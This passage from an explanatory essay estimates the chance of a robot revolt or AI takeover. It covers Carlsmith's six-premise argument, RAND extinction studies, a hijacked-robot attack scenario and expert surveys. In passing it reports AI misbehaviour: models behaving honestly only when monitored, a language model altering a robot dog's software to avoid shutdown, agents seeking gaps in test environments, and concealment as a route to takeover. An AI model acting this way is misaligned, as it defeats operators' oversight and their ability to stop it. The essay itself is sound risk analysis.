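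### Too few warnings, or warnings nobody acts on

The faster machines improve, the less time there is for smaller incidents to give warning before a harmless machine becomes a dangerous one. This is why Singer allowed that the last stages might go by too quickly for people to see. Suppose each smaller incident has a 15% chance of leading to a response strong enough to prevent the large one. With ten such incidents, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. With three, it is 39%.

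Fixing visible faults can also make later warnings rarer without making the robots much safer. If a maker retrains its robots each time one openly resists being stopped, the retraining removes open resistance more reliably than hidden resistance. Any robots that resist only when nobody is watching remain, while the falling number of incidents looks like progress. Some models in the peer-preservation experiments already behaved honestly only when they expected to be monitored.

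A response can also treat the wrong part of the problem. Cotra told Axios that only securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, with the same motives, will keep looking for gaps. She wants developers to remove the motive to cheat, and wants common rules enforced on all of them. A company that pauses to secure its test environments can truthfully report that it responded to the warning, and still leave its next model with the same motive to escape them.

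One reason robots may give more warning than software is that a robot army needs factories, chargers and parts, while a program can copy itself unseen. A lasting takeover that began with today's 54,000 humanoids would require years of construction, which would be hard to hide from satellites and tax offices. There would be less warning if the robots were already in place for ordinary work, because people would have no build-up to notice and a changed instruction or software update would take only minutes to spread.

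## How the conditions combine

Each extra condition makes a revolt less likely, but how much less depends on whether the conditions tend to occur together. If each of the six has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If the first has a 50% chance and each later one has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance rises to 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 30%.

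The second calculation follows the general rule for joint conditions, and the first is a special case of it:

P(all six) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × … × P(sixth, given the first five)

Multiplying six separately estimated probabilities assumes that the conditions are independent, which is almost certainly false for robots.

### Conditions that share a cause

If robots became cheaper and more general, their ability, numbers and endurance would rise together. A robot that can learn a new job from a few minutes of demonstrations is useful to more buyers. More sales lower the price, which brings in still more buyers. These robots can also learn to charge, repair and assemble other robots.

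The six conditions might depend on which of two equally likely futures occurs. In one, robots are cheap and general, and each condition has a 90% chance. In the other, robots stay expensive and clumsy, and each has a 10% chance. Averaged over both futures, each condition has a 50% chance, so estimating them one at a time would give the same six answers as in the first calculation. But the chance that all six hold is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 27%.

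Some links between the conditions lower the risk. A country full of robots would see more small accidents and hijackings, which could lead to better stops and stricter rules. If this lowered the chance that warning and stopping fail in the robot-rich future from 90% to 20%, the 27% would fall to 6%. A forecaster who counts only the links that raise the risk can be as wrong as one who ignores links altogether.

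### Paths that a list leaves out

Leaving out alternative paths to the same harm makes an estimate too low. A robot's hostile aim could come from an outsider, a supplier, an insider, an owner or the robot's own diverged goal. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An estimate that counted only the robot's own goal would use 10% instead, and the final probability would be about a quarter of what it should be.

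An analysis can also leave out whole chains of conditions that lead to the same harm. For example, a hostile AI system might hire people instead of using robots. If three independent chains each have a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 14%, so showing that one chain is unlikely doesn't show that the harm is unlikely.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered systems that make plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy.

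| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
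| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

Carlsmith asked people to treat the numbers as tentative. The lowest and highest values he found reasonable gave results of about 1% and about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood".

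Carlsmith also discusses how multiplying many steps can mislead. People may fail to imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true, and so treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. They may also hesitate to call anything more than 90% likely. Ten steps at 90% give a product of 35%, and twenty give 12%, so splitting an argument more finely can lower the answer without any new evidence. Carlsmith checked for this by restating his argument in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. He acknowledges that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

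His 5% figure is also a lower bound for the kind of catastrophe he describes, which could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build these systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. The figure also excludes misuse, in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

Open Philanthropy asked about a dozen people to review the draft, and their own estimates ranged from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than 75%. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, agreed that the chance was at least 5% but called that number "much too low". Another reviewer objected to Carlsmith's framing, which lists what has to go wrong before a catastrophe. One could also list what has to go right before people are lastingly safe. If safety needed six things with a 90% chance each, the chance of failure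 would be 47%. Both lists can describe the same world, so if a forecaster gets very different answers from them, at least one set of numbers is wrong.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a 2025 study he led at RAND, a US research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. His team doubted that percentages were much use to policymakers, so they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, then tried to refute it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everybody, not whether it would try.

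The team didn't think AI could cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. Engineered diseases were harder to dismiss. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Several germs together might kill close to 100%, but an AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. In the third scenario, an AI secretly arranges for factories to make a few hundred megatons of gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. That could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

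The study, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), is more tentative about two of these. The researchers could not determine whether the disease scenario was a likely extinction risk. They accepted that the gases could cause extinction, but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report, concludes that a hostile AI would need all four of the following to succeed: the goal of causing human extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The list gives no probabilities, so it avoids the errors that come from multiplying them, but readers also can't use it to judge how worried to be.

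Its standard, human extinction, is also far more extreme than any of the three outcomes of a robot revolt. Neither a war that left 800,000 survivors nor a dictatorship enforced by robots would meet it. The finding about nuclear weapons is therefore no reason to worry less about mass attacks or takeovers.

| Condition for a revolt | In Carlsmith's argument | In RAND's list |
|---|---|---|
| Redirectable ability | First two premises | Control over physical systems |
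| A hostile direction | Third premise, and part of the fourth | An objective to cause extinction |
| Joint action | Assumed when he adds up the damage from many systems | Not listed |
| Enough force | Part of the fifth premise | Control over physical systems |
| Endurance without people | Part of the fifth premise | Running without maintainers |
| Failure of warning and stopping | Fourth and fifth premises | Persuasion and concealment |

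Most of what a robot revolt would add to a software failure falls under Carlsmith's fifth premise, to which he assigns a single probability of 40%. RAND treats endurance as a separate requirement from force. Turchin suggested that an AI willing to perish could kill everyone without machines to replace people, but on RAND's account, an AI bent on extinction would still have to survive society's collapse long enough to find the last survivors.

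### What bodies add

Neither model requires robots. RAND's researchers, as quoted in The Sociable, say an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act physically. An AI with robots would have to deceive fewer people and could send machines where no person would go for it. Robots therefore make it easier to meet two of RAND's four requirements, control over physical systems and persuasion. Good enough robots would also help with a third, maintenance.

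*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes what could happen if AI that matched people at every intellectual task could control the robots already in service. An attacker might then be "one software update or hack away" from using them. In the paper's example, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other vehicles block the roads to keep out emergency services, and driverless locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container traffic.

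The scenario assumes AI that didn't exist when the scenario was written, and it assumes that nobody notices the explosives. But most of its force comes from vehicles, drones and stored fuel, so the small number of humanoids and their short running time are weak objections to it.

Vermeer and colleagues consider general-purpose robots riskier than specialised ones, because a hijacker can do more with them. They recommend giving a robot only the features its job requires. A robot without enough computing power to run a large AI model is less useful to an attacker who wants to install one. If the attacker runs the model elsewhere, the robots depend on a network that defenders can cut. Limiting a robot's computing power therefore reduces what an attacker can make it do and makes it easier to stop. They also suggest installing updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised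 charging station. This would slow a hostile update, though an altered update from the maker would still arrive by the authorised route. The restrictions also cost money, because the features that make a robot dangerous are often the ones buyers want.

### The two routes as chains

Misuse and goal divergence have to meet the same six conditions, but they meet them in different ways.

| Condition | Misuse | Goal divergence | Easier for |
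|---|---|---|---|
| Redirectable ability | A person supplies the order or the missing training | The robot works out a harmful use of its own skills | Misuse |
| A hostile direction | Somebody wants the harm and gets access | Training leaves a conflicting aim that tests miss | Misuse |
| Joint action | One order or update reaches many robots | Robots share a trigger, or their planners recruit one another | Misuse |
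| Enough force | Motors, weapons and places within reach | The same | Neither |
| Endurance without people | A ruler pays or compels workers | Machines do the work, or get people to do it | Misuse, if the person rules a country |
| Failure of warning and stopping | The owner controls the stop, or an intruder blocks it | The robots evade or block their operators | Misuse, if the person is the owner |

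Robots can use the same force whether they are pursuing their own aims or a person's, because physical limits such as battery life don't change with the aim. The tools for stopping them are also largely the same, but an owner who ordered the attack won't use them. Any other attacker, whether a hacker or a planning system whose goals have diverged from its operators' goals, has to deal with operators who want the robots to stop.

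#### A local incident

Researchers have separately demonstrated most of the steps in the misuse route. Laflamme took full control of a humanoid, and Al Nahian and colleagues got a robot arm to cut a toy hand. An attacker still needs a motive and a victim within reach.

The goal-divergence chain is nearly as short, but the evidence for it is incomplete. In Palisade's trials, a language model changed a robot dog's software to avoid shutdown, which shows interference with an operator but not violence against one. The imagined warehouse robot that guards its stop button would go from interference to violence if it pushed somebody.

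#### A mass attack

A hijacker or an insider at the manufacturer can choose when the robots attack. Vermeer and colleagues expect the scale of harm to grow with the attacker's resources. They think one person could cause a mass-casualty event, an organised group could cause several, and a state could wage general war with robots. They also think a misaligned AI could coordinate attacks on a large scale.

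Robots with a diverged goal have more difficulty acting at the same time, because each may resist only when somebody reaches for its stop button. But a fleet-wide recall would threaten them all with shutdown on the same day, so operators could trigger the attack by trying to fix the fault. They could reduce that risk by recalling a few robots first.

In the first hours, defenders may not know which route they face. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played senior US security officials during a huge cyberattack. AI had taken control of robots, drones, and power and water systems, but at first nobody could say who was responsible. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A week later in the game, they learned that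 uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack.

The participants said they wanted a plan to find compromised systems, including robots, and shut them down, whoever was to blame. They thought the United States had no such plan. Exercises like this show what officials think they would need, but four two-hour sessions can't show how well a government would cope. Still, a plan to shut down robots would help on either route, while retaliating against China over a rogue AI could start a war.

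#### A lasting takeover

A hacker would probably lose control of the robots when their makers changed the keys or fixed the software, so misuse leads to a lasting takeover mainly when the attacker already runs the government or soon comes to run it. A government has the tax revenue, power stations and employees to use robots that need a lot of maintenance. It also controls the police who would otherwise stop the takeover.

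The last two conditions, enduring and never being stopped, are much harder for robots with their own aims to meet, because they start without the workers and police that a human ruler has. An AI system that had won over a government could borrow that government's workers and police, and would then meet both conditions in the same way a human ruler does.

#### Adding the routes together

The conditions that both routes share also affect how the two estimates combine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that robots in some country have a 20% chance of having enough force to carry out a mass attack before anybody can stop them. Suppose the other conditions have a 30% chance of holding through misuse and a 5% chance through goal divergence, independently of each other. Misuse alone then gives 6%, goal divergence alone gives 1%, and the chance of at least one is

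0.20 × (1 − 0.70 × 0.95) = 6.7%

Removing goal divergence would lower this to 6%. Halving the shared 20%, for example with weaker motors or faster stops, would lower it to 3.4%. With these numbers, a country gains more from limiting force and improving stops than from solving alignment. The result would differ for a takeover in which the owner controls the stops, because the two routes would have less in common.

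### How far experts disagree

No available expert survey gives a probability for a robot revolt. The closest estimates cover harm from AI in general, and they depend heavily on how severe the harm must be to count.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and members of the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Respondents mostly expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

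Their estimates were much lower for a catastrophe in which AI leads to the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They also depended on how fast AI improves by 2030:

| Median expert's chance | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both physical and mental tasks, which would mean much better robots.

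Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about harms over the following five years. The experts estimated that, without extra precautions, there was a 21% chance of catastrophe from people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and about a 17% chance from AI misalignment. With practical precautions, their estimates fell to 12% and 9%.

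These five-year figures are far above the 0.08% to 1% in the other survey, but the experts were answering a different question. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, whereas the other survey's threshold was the death of a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people. They also point out that catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated, so it would be wrong to combine the percentages as if the risks were independent. The two categories correspond roughly to misuse and goal divergence, which would mean these experts thought misuse slightly more likely.

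Estimates of the worst outcomes vary even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a 2023 survey of AI researchers with an audience at Harvard. The researchers' median estimate for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%, and their mean was 16.2%, which indicates that a minority gave very high answers. The audience's mean was 50.5% before the event, but its members had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known people of up to 99.9%, and warns that many of them give no date and use different definitions of doom.

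*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found broad agreement among experts that the systems of the time couldn't cause a loss of control, but none on how likely one was in the future. The agreement about existing systems may not last. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted in September that AI agents had recently acted in ways that resembled the behavior people fear.

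Much of the disagreement about goal divergence concerns the sixth condition, the failure of warning and stopping. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that power-seeking systems would not do $1 trillion of damage, partly because he expected people to have seen warnings by then. He also had large doubts about the hostile direction, giving his third premise only 40% and saying he found its difficulty hard to judge.

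Disagreement about misuse by a government is as much about politics as about technology. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert in the same survey gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more of these democracies to become authoritarian argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.
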